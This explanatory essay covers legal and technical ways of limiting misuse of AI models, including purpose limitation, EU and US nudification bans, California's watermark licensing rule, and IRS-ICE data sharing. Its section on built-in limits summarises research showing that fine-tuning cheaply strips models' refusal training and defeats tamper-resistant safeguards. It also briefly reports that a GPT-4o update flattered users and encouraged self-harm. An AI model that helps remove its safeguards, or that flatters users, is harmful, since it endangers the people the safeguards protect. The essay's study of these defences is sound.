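Lawmakers could tie each model to the purpose it was made for, as data-protection law does with personal records. Or they could ban particular harmful uses without restricting the models themselves. The main test of such bans so far has involved "nudification" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

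### Purpose limitation for models

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want to extend the GDPR's purpose limitation principle from personal data to trained models. They use a hypothetical depression detector to explain the problem.

Researchers at a public university hospital want to diagnose depression from speech. Psychiatric patients volunteer their medical records and voice recordings because the research might improve psychiatric care. The researchers anonymise the data and train a model on it. The hospital later passes the model to an insurer, which runs it on people who call its hotline, or to a company that assesses job interviews. Applicants who sound depressed may then lose out without learning why.

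The GDPR does little to prevent the transfer, because it covers only personal data, information about identifiable people. As long as the researchers can link a recording to a patient, they may use it only for purposes compatible with the one it was collected for, but that limit ends once they anonymise the recordings. The weights may be anonymous too, especially if the researchers used a technique such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to hide what any one person contributed. If so, the GDPR does not stop the hospital from giving the weights to anyone.

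The GDPR applies again when the company analyses an applicant's voice, since a prediction that a particular woman is depressed is personal data about her. She was never one of the patients, so the hospital's promise to them does not protect her, but she has her own rights under the GDPR, and the company may need her consent. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that applicants often have to consent or give up their application. They therefore want to regulate the model before anyone uses it on her.

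This argument is weaker for models that can reproduce names or passages from their training data, because their weights may count as personal data. Even then, a company that wants to reuse data decides for itself whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and it does not need to make that decision if people consent.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. People could train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. Anyone who trains a model on a dataset would also have to prove what those purposes were. The second rule would close a loophole in which a hospital keeps its model but gives a company the anonymised recordings to train its own detector. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank, a large store of health data for research, which shared anonymised datasets with insurance providers.

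Before training a model, developers would have to assess how others might reuse it, including in ways they did not intend. If they found a high-risk reuse, such as screening job applicants, they would have to enter the model in a public register. A developer could then publish the model's weights only if a supervisory authority allowed it. The authority could instead insist on hosted access, so that the developer could turn away people with other purposes. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest that the European Commission's AI Office, which already helps to oversee the EU AI Act, take on this role.

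The proposal suits the depression detector well. The hospital knows what its patients agreed to, and the interview company is a business that inspectors could find and that would have to show them where its model came from. With only a licence banning employment screening, the hospital would have to discover the misuse itself and perhaps sue over it.

The weak point of Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal is that the developer's own risk assessment determines whether the authority hears about the model. They criticise the AI Act for letting providers decide that their own systems are not high-risk, and their proposal partly shares this fault.

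### A model with no single purpose

The rules are much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Language models learn largely from text that people posted online, rarely for the purpose of training an AI. If the writers' purposes count, almost nobody could lawfully train such a model. If the developer's purpose in gathering the text counts, the developer can say it wanted to build a model for general use, and nearly any later use would comply, including screening applicants. A developer could instead register a list of approved purposes, but then a diabetes charity's chatbot would be illegal until somebody added health advice to the list.

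Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would require developers to register powerful open models in any case. For these models, the authority's decision on publication would matter more than the stated purpose. They say that purpose limitation "does not prevent models from being freely published", but under their scheme the authority could refuse publication for the most capable ones. If it allowed publication, the law would bind everyone who downloaded the model to the stated purpose, but inspectors would have as much trouble as developers in seeing what people run on their own computers.

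People can also get round the rules by using a general-purpose model. An employer who could not get the hospital's detector could play a recording of an applicant to a model that understands speech and ask whether she sounds depressed. No psychiatric patient would have been misled, but the applicant would be no better off. To protect her, the law would have to forbid employers to screen for depression, whichever model they used.

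### When a system's purpose changes under the AI Act

The EU AI Act also refers to purposes, but mostly allows people to change them. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The strictest duties apply to systems whose purposes the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and health insurance pricing. Under Article 25, a company that changes an existing system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider.

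The interview company could therefore sell the hospital's detector as a screening tool if it managed the risks, wrote the documentation and completed a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements that makers of recruitment tools carry out themselves. A regulator might still stop the company by treating the detector as a system that infers emotions, which the Act bans in workplaces. Otherwise the new purpose would be lawful under the Act, even though the patients never agreed to it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that providers of high-risk systems must disclose why the data was originally collected, but the new purpose does not have to be compatible with the original one.

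For a general-purpose model, Article 25 is more practical than purpose limitation. A firm that turns Llama into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and nobody has to work out what Llama was originally for. Before the text was final, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier feared that people could avoid the Act by releasing models as open source. The final Act exempts open-source systems, but not high-risk or banned ones. It is too early to tell how well this works, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

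### San Francisco's lawsuit

Nudification services are a good test of laws against particular uses, because many of them rely on open models and hardly anyone defends the services. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most-visited sites.

The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) describes how people fine-tuned open image generators on further images until the models could keep a person's face and replace the clothed body with a nude one. Some developers later added safeguards to new releases, but the earlier releases and the fine-tuned versions continued to circulate. Operators then built websites where a customer only had to upload a photograph. Two of the best-known sites asked users to have consent but, according to the complaint, accepted any picture.

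Chiu sued the people who ran the sites, not the developers of the models. His case did not depend on any licence, so he did not have to establish which model a site used or whether the model's terms had carried over when it was copied. He did have to find the operators. The complaint names companies registered in the United States, Britain and Estonia, and individuals living in Estonia, Spain, Illinois and China.

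Briver, a New Mexico company that had run two sites, was the first to settle. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), it accepted a permanent ban on operating such sites and agreed to pay $100,000. Some domain registrars, the companies that register web addresses, also helped take sites down. By June 2025, ten sites were offline or inaccessible from California.

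In February 2026 Chiu gave Mantzarlis an update on the case (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026). His office had served court papers on eight defendants, and two of them, Briver and the man in Illinois, had settled. It expected to win by default against three companies registered in Britain and Estonia, which had not contested the case. It was still trying to serve the defendant in China. Eleven sites had shut down, "at least in California".

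The two defendants who settled were both based in the United States, roughly as Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had predicted to Fortune (2024). She expected foreign operators to be hard to bring to justice but thought default judgments might lead to orders affecting their domain names. A drawback of default judgments and settlements is that no defendant argues the law. In the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025), legal experts warned that such litigation might lead to broader free-speech challenges under the First Amendment.

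The trade as a whole did not shrink. Indicator, a news site that covers digital deception, found that ten of the top sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of them was Clothoff, which Chiu's complaint linked to a company with an office in Los Angeles. That month Italy's data-protection authority barred Clothoff from processing Italian users' data, MLex reported in *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025).

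Chiu has since turned to companies that the operators depend on and that he can easily reach. In July 2026, he sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in their stores, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026).

### Laws against publishing the images

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with EU rules, which set no fixed deadline for removal.

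The Act targets publication, so it helps a woman whose classmate has posted a fake nude of her on a large social network. It does much less about the website that made the picture, because the site may have sent it only to the classmate. She also has to find the picture before she can ask for its removal. Shultz and colleagues criticise EU law for this reliance on victims, and a deadline that starts with a request does not remove that reliance.

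Prosecutors have also acted against sites that publish the images. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized several, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September Manhattan prosecutors seized the domains of 12 sites that sold fake pornography of about 1,200 real people, most of them women in public life. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that the case began with a single complaint and relied on a state law against distributing such images. Nobody had been charged, and the district attorney, Alvin Bragg, acknowledged that many more sites were still running.

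Seizing a website's domain name helps, because its pages stop attracting visitors and search engines have less to show. But the operators still have their models and pictures, and unless someone arrests them, they can register another name.

### The EU ban on nudification

The EU has gone further by banning the tools. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban covers both supplying and using such systems. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

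The ban also covers general image generators and chatbots whose providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent such images. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes the largest public scandal, in which users of the social network X made countless sexual deepfakes with its chatbot, Grok, in early 2026. The threat of a fine should work better against the company behind a mainstream chatbot than against an anonymous website, because the company has revenue to lose.

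Open models posed a particular problem for the drafters. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch warned that if developers were liable for every conceivable misuse by others, the rules would cripple open research and leave the market to a few large companies. According to Köver, the rules take account of this by making anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, liable as the maker of a new system. This assigns liability sensibly, but the authorities still have to find the person who modified the model.

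Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. That is far above the 2025 figure, although the two lists may not contain the same sites. The sites' main protection was a box to tick or a warning to click through about consent. The testers uploaded a photorealistic image of an invented person to avoid undressing a real one. No site rejected the image because of its content, and six produced a nude for free.

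This test could not show that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman in the picture did not exist. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either to see how the sites process photographs or a legally protected way to test them with pictures donated by real people. One day is also too short to judge a ban. The tenth site, which NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes as governed by Estonian law, did appear to be gone.

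At least two of the ten sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen. Many of Alibaba's Qwen models have permissive licences, so these operators may not have broken any licence term. The ban applies to them regardless, so a statute has a clear advantage here over a responsible-use licence.

Enforcement is mainly the job of national authorities, and many countries were slow to prepare. Only eight member states had designated an authority while lawmakers were still working on the ban, according to Tech Policy Press. Germany gave the job to its network regulator, with more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. Austria had not named an authority by the day the ban began, according to Grüne (2026), a press release from the country's Green party. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The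 Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools.

Even a well-enforced ban would not reach everyone. The AI Act does not bind individuals who use a system for purely personal purposes, so a man who runs an altered image model at home would answer only to criminal law, and only if he were discovered. The models also remain available. Hugging Face forbids sexual images of people who have not consented, but researchers at AI Forensics found that only 3% of the Spaces they audited, which are small apps hosted on the site, moderated their own output. The Next Web, which reported the audit, argues that bans on apps leave the underlying capability in place. A Space that undresses people in photos might count as a banned system, since it is a running service, but a file of weights fits the definition less easily. Shultz and colleagues want the EU rules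 to cover the misuse of open-weight models too, and want hosts, app stores, payment providers and domain registrars to have legal duties.

### A licence term that the law requires

California combines legislation with licensing. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) applies to companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and offer a free tool that people can use to check where the material came from.

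The state canneasily monitor how others use a system they license from such a company, so it relies on the company's contracts. The company must require each licensee to keep the system able to add the marker. If it learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. A company that breaks the Act faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to National Law Review. If a licensee keeps using the system after losing its licence, the state's attorney general or a city or county lawyer can ask a court to stop it.

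Limits set by law fix two weaknesses of voluntary use restrictions. A developer cannot drop them when they become commercially inconvenient, and it does not have to pay for a lawsuit against the licensee to enforce them. They are also chosen by legislators rather than companies, which addresses the complaint that developers are making law for everyone else.

However, the duty to revoke depends on what the company knows. A business that licenses its image generator to 30 corporate customers will probably notice if their pictures lack the marker. A developer that publishes weights may have thousands of licensees whom it cannot name. The 96-hour deadline for revoking a licence never starts if the developer doesn't learn of a violation, so it may prefer not to look for one. Many open licences also conflict with the duty. Apache 2.0 and BigScience's OpenRAIL-M both grant irrevocable rights, so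 a developer covered by the Act could not simply use either for an image model and still be able to revoke the licence as required.

The Act was due to take effect in January 2026, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) widened it and postponed it to 2 August 2026. TechInformed reports that the Act is now in effect. The amendment also places duties on businesses that distribute the source code of generative AI systems, though LexBlog notes that these start later. A site that offers models for download is much easier to find than the people who download them.

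## The case for limits built into models or access

Licences and statutes forbid certain uses, but enforcing them depends on somebody noticing a breach. Some researchers prefer limits that work whether or not anyone obeys them. In the strictest version of this view, the only real limits on a model's use are what it cannot do and who cannot obtain it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the designers of some contact-tracing apps reasoned similarly and built them to collect less data so that there would be less to misuse.

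A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, make its safeguards harder to remove, leave hazardous material out of its training data, or keep the weights on a server and choose who gets access. Researchers have repeatedly tested the first three on models whose weights they could alter.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training comes near the end of a model's development. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and then on ratings that favour refusing, until it also refuses harmful requests that were not among the examples. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it learned earlier in place, so a model that declines to discuss nerve agents may still retain knowledge of their chemistry.

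Refusals stop people who won't try to get around them, such as a teenager who asks about explosives out of curiosity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users of open-weight models lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, but highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern.

Anyone who holds the weights can undo refusal training cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20 to use, compromised a commercial model's safety training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its customers' emails could make it refuse less, and might never check whether it had.

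Lack of skill is also a weaker barrier than it seems, because one skilled person can disable a model's safeguards for everyone else. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Once someone shares such a model, others only have to download it.

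### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards survive deliberate modification by someone who has the weights. Researchers usually measure it in steps of fine-tuning, each of which slightly adjusts the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. The upper limit is the effort needed to train a new model, since an attacker who could do that would not need to tamper with an existing one.

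In August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues presented a method called TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first suppressed knowledge of a hazardous subject in Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Then, in each round of training, they simulated attackers who fine-tuned the model for 64 steps, measured how much of the hazardous ability came back, and adjusted the weights so that the same attack would recover less. The training penalised both this recovery and any loss of ordinary ability. A developer can weight the two penalties to choose how much usefulness to give up for resistance.

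Tamirisa and colleagues tested the resulting model against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, including many not used in training. They then gave it multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge without containing it. Each question has four answers, so guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject.

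| Subject | Llama 3 8B without the safeguard | RMU, average after attacks | TAR, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% |

RMU had almost stopped working after the attacks, while TAR kept the model's accuracy close to guessing. However, TAR lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, attempts to extract harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the standard Llama model.

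Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test five times with the developers' own model, code and settings, changing only that they allowed random variation between runs. This could be enough to make the defence fail. TAR failed in the same way, and other small changes to the tests also produced very different results.

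Qi and colleagues accepted that such defences may still make attacks harder, but objected that developers claimed too much for them. They gave the example of TL-15, a burglary rating which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Legislators cannot learn anything so specific from the phrase "tamper-resistant". One of the researchers, Peter Henderson, has also doubted, in an article with Lemley, that developers' terms of use are enforceable.

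Later tests support this caution. Casper and colleagues found that defence papers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but even the best defences lasted only several hundred in outside tests. Hossain and colleagues then built a common set of tests and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences such as TAR. The tests scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its general ability. At least one kind of tampering worked on each model, and every model's highest harm score was above 0.74.

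Step counts can also make tampering sound harder than it is. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that attackers may have an AI model to help with the engineering. In that case, tamper resistance depends mostly on how much an attacker has to spend.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

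According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject have tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Developers can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the subject by filtering it out of the training data. Anyone who holds the weights then has no hidden knowledge to recover and has to teach the model the subject.

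*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this idea. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on unfiltered data. The strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on dual-use biology, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small AI classifier in the final phase to keep some harmless documents that the term list would have removed. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model.

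The filtered models did much worse on questions about dual-use biology. On a version of the test that did not show the possible answers, they scored about as well as chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had added safeguards after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text from Wikipedia did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly defeated the added safeguards.

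O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very many, and that anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They consider the difficulty of finding good training material a stronger barrier. The researchers who made the test questions and related text collections spent more than $200,000 on them, and real weapons knowledge should be harder to collect than these stand-ins. This barrier is plausible, but nobody has measured how large it is.

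Someone who holds the weights can also give the model a document to read. In a 1,000-question test, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how the model processes such passages helped, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. Their argument depends on whether a model without background knowledge can understand a specialist paper as well as a model that has it. Casper and colleagues report that nobody has tested this directly in large models.

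Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied whether filtering training data still works as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Instead of discarding whole documents, they blocked training on individual medical words and phrases, so the rest of each document could still be used. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest did as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Discarding whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. Filtering by word and phrase left general science scores intact but slightly reduced scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

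The filtering also held up better under fine-tuning. Restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as much text as restoring a model that had "unlearned" medicine through RMU. The gap widened with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model was still much smaller than those people use for serious work.

Filtering medical knowledge out of a model also blocks harmless uses. A diabetes charity, for example, could not use such a model to explain blood-sugar readings. It could add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, but so could anyone else. Casper and colleagues raise a similar problem with hacking, where defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. They also point out that one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was ineffective, so success may depend on details that developers rarely publish.

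In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenged the main result of the *Deep Ignorance* study. Rosati had earlier created RepNoise, one of the defences that Qi and colleagues found inadequate. His team replaced step counts with a stricter measure, recovery time, which is the number of updates an attacker needs to bring a model's error on the forbidden task below a chosen level. To certify a model, a developer has to guarantee a minimum recovery time, and the team proved that no such guarantee can rest only on how much information about the excluded data remains in the weights. Two models can give identical answers when released and still learn at very different speeds. In one mathematical construction, a model with no information about the task learned it in a single update.

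They then re-tested the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, running each condition three times for 293 updates. In the ordinary comparison, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the questions it was training on and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. After an inexpensive change that left its answers at release the same, the filtered model reached 69.3%. On new questions it scored 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the original filtered one. A change that users would not notice could therefore erase or reverse the apparent benefit of filtering.

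These runs were much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study and involved a single subject. A filtered model still knows less when it is released, which matters for everyone who uses it without modifying it. But the strongest evidence that a developer could build a lasting limit into open weights is now in doubt, because nobody can say how much of the measured resistance came from the filtering.

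Most developers report very little work of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a few sentences. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, had published tests of what happened when somebody tampered with the model. Developers may have done the work without reporting it.

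### Keeping the weights back

People who use a hosted model cannot alter its weights, and the provider can check who they are and correct its own mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

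Hosting doesn't remove every weakness. Many providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and the $0.20 experiment used such a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting open weights leaves the more fundamental problem untouched. This is a good argument against treating every hosted model as safe, but it overlooks the control a provider keeps. OpenAI can inspect the training examples, test the altered model and delete it. Customers may disguise harmful examples, and Casper and colleagues list detecting them as an open problem, but the altered model remains on OpenAI's servers. A developer that has published its weights can't delete the copies other people have altered.

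Staged release falls between hosting a model and publishing it. The developer first gives access to a small group, perhaps vetted researchers or paying testers, and admits more people as it learns how they use the model. Along the way, it can change the safeguards or cancel the final stage. Henderson and Lemley recount that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered making this compulsory in 2024. In one version, a government agency would have to approve a model's licence before the developer could release the weights.

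Staged release offers protection only while access is still limited. Any vetted user who receives the weights can leak them, and vetting no longer matters once they are published. Staging is most useful for harms that show up early. Testers might discover that a model gives dangerous medical advice, but they are unlikely to include the person who will later use it to stalk someone.

Several techniques would let people run part of a model themselves without getting all of it. The developer could keep some of the weights on its own server, so the user's copy would not work alone. But attackers can sometimes reconstruct the hidden part, and constant communication with the server slows the model down. A developer could also lock a model to particular secure chips, though smaller developers might not be able to afford them. Or it could encrypt the weights so the model works only on inputs the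 developer has also encrypted. According to Casper and colleagues, this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the number in Llama 4 Scout. They see all these techniques as possible stages on the way to an open release, not as open releases themselves.

### Uses that need no special knowledge

The experiments on filtering concern subjects such as virology, where the danger lies in facts that appear in relatively few documents. Many of the uses that licences forbid don't depend on rare knowledge. One example is harassment, which most developers' policies forbid. A man who wants to frighten his former wife, and already has her new address, needs a model that writes fluent letters. To make a model unable to write the threatening letter, a developer would have to make it bad at writing letters in general, including letters of condolence.

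A model that sorts a shop's emails into complaints and compliments can also be used for surveillance, to sort intercepted messages by political opinion. Henderson and Lemley note that a phishing message, meant to trick someone into revealing a password or sending money, can look identical to a harmless email. They think a reasonable technical safeguard is impossible in many such cases.

The evidence on filtering supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which removing toxic and other harmful text from the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues tested one set of these models themselves and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering can suppress knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything,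 which a model can show without precise knowledge. This hypothesis fits the cases of the threatening letter and the intercepted emails.

An image generator trained without pictures of naked people would probably draw a naked body badly, so filtering the training data might hinder nudification at first. But the operators in the San Francisco case had fine-tuned their models on further images, and pictures of naked people are easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues' argument about biological weapons relies on training material being hard to collect, which would hardly slow these operators down.

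Refusal training can help when a request reveals its purpose. A model may refuse to write a letter "that will make her afraid to leave the house" but write one mentioning that the sender saw her at the station on Tuesday. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals and ask for the first letter.

Hosted access works better, because a provider can see more than one request at a time. If an account produces 200 letters to the same woman in a week, the provider can investigate and close it. A customer who asks a model to sort messages into groups A and B without saying what the groups mean is harder to catch. And a police force may tell the provider openly that it wants to monitor protesters. The outcome then depends on whether the provider's rules forbid this and whether the provider keeps to them under pressure, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon over its hosted model,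 Claude.

Harassment and surveillance are a serious problem for the strict view, because the model can always do what the user wants and the only available limit is on who may use it and for what. The provider needs an acceptable-use policy to set that limit, so however well it enforces the policy, it is still relying on a written rule.

### The objection from openness

Critics say access control gives up what makes open models valuable. Whoever chooses the vetted users is likely to favour established universities and large companies over a student in Nairobi or a researcher who has criticised the developer. A hospital that will not send patients' records to an outside server cannot use a hosted model to process them. Casper and colleagues, who want better safeguards, agree that open weights spread power more widely and allow independent research. After DeepSeek released R1, for example,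 outsiders could study the safety of a model close to the best available.

Supporters of access control reply that developers can choose from many degrees of access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers who want to publish advanced models should treat safeguards designed for open release as part of their commitment to openness. It concedes that these safeguards are at an early stage and that even heavily protected hosted models can be manipulated. After the re-test of *Deep Ignorance*, developers who accept this proposal have few dependable safeguards.

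It would be better to reserve access control for the few models that could help someone cause mass harm. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, even with safeguards. For such a model, withholding the weights is the only one of the four methods that does not depend on what a determined attacker can undo. The loss of openness would be limited, since most models would remain free to download. It might also be temporary, because open models have tended to lag only months behind the best hosted ones. Withholding one model would then allow time to develop vaccines or other defences, provided that no other developer published an equally capable model.

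The case for access control does not extend to harassment or surveillance. Even modest language models can write a threatening letter or sort emails by the opinions they express, so access control would have to cover almost all models. It would also come too late, since millions of people already have copies.

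## Government databases put to new uses

A government agency controls access to its records much as a developer controls access to a model on its own servers. Governments have still sought new uses for American tax returns, Singaporean contact-tracing data, Indian identity numbers, asylum seekers' fingerprints and American census answers, and the results have varied.

### American tax records

Section 6103 of the tax code, which dates from the Tax Reform Act of 1976, bars federal employees from disclosing a tax return, or information from one, unless a listed exception applies. Judge Harry Edwards (2026) writes in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* that President Richard Nixon's White House tried to harass the people on its "enemies list", and that after the Watergate scandal Congress set out to keep tax records away from politicians.

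One exception covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. An agency must ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in writing, giving the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years concerned, the law it is enforcing and its reason for asking. Only officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation may receive the information, and they may use it only for that investigation.

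Many immigrants who have no right to live in the United States pay tax under a special tax number because they cannot get a Social Security number. The IRS instructed staff in its manual to reject any request that sought only an address. In 2017, it told the *Washington Post* that it had no authority to share tax data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people.

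In early 2025, newspapers reported that the Trump administration wanted the IRS to supply the addresses of 700,000 immigrants. On 7 April the IRS and the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, signed an agreement that let ICE request the addresses of people with final deportation orders whom it was investigating for the crime of failing to leave. *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the acting head of the IRS, Melanie Krause, resigned in protest. On paper, the agreement kept the conditions in the statute. ICE would include an address in each request, and the IRS would send back incomplete requests.

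That summer ICE sent the IRS a file on about 1.28 million people, and the IRS returned 47,289 addresses. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains that, for most of these matches, the IRS's system compared the name and tax number in ICE's file with its own records and, if they agreed, released the person's last known address. It checked only that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a postcode. Law & Crime quotes an appeals court as saying that "any random five or nine digits" would do. Some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address". A single ICE employee received all the results, although the law reserves them for the people working on each investigation.

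Three groups of organisations went to court, and the rulings can look contradictory. Immigrant groups sued in March 2025, before the IRS had sent ICE anything under the agreement. They argued that the statute did not let the IRS disclose only an address. On 24 February 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that they would probably lose. The statute's exception does not cover information that taxpayers supply, but Congress specified that a taxpayer's identity, including the mailing address, does not count as such information. Judge Edwards concluded that the IRS must disclose an address when it receives a valid request. The IRS's manual made no difference, because judges decide for themselves what a statute means.

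In the other Washington case, the Center for Taxpayer Rights and its fellow plaintiffs challenged what the IRS had actually done. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked further sharing on 21 November 2025. Three months later, after the IRS had admitted how its matching worked, she found that it had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times" (Hussein, 2026, *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE ‘approximately 42,695 times’*). That figure counts every address the IRS released by matching tax numbers, because in those cases it never checked that ICE had supplied an address. The IRS's own estimate is much lower because it counts only people whose addresses in ICE's file were potentially incomplete, which the agency put at under 5% of 47,289, or fewer than about 2,400.

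On 8 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld Kollar-Kotelly's block. It had ruled for the government in February because the agreement, as written, followed the statute. The procedure the IRS used violated the statute because it did not require ICE to submit an address or limit the results to people working on the investigation. When the government complained that the order would hinder law enforcement, the judges replied "that's a gripe with Congress, not the court," according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026).

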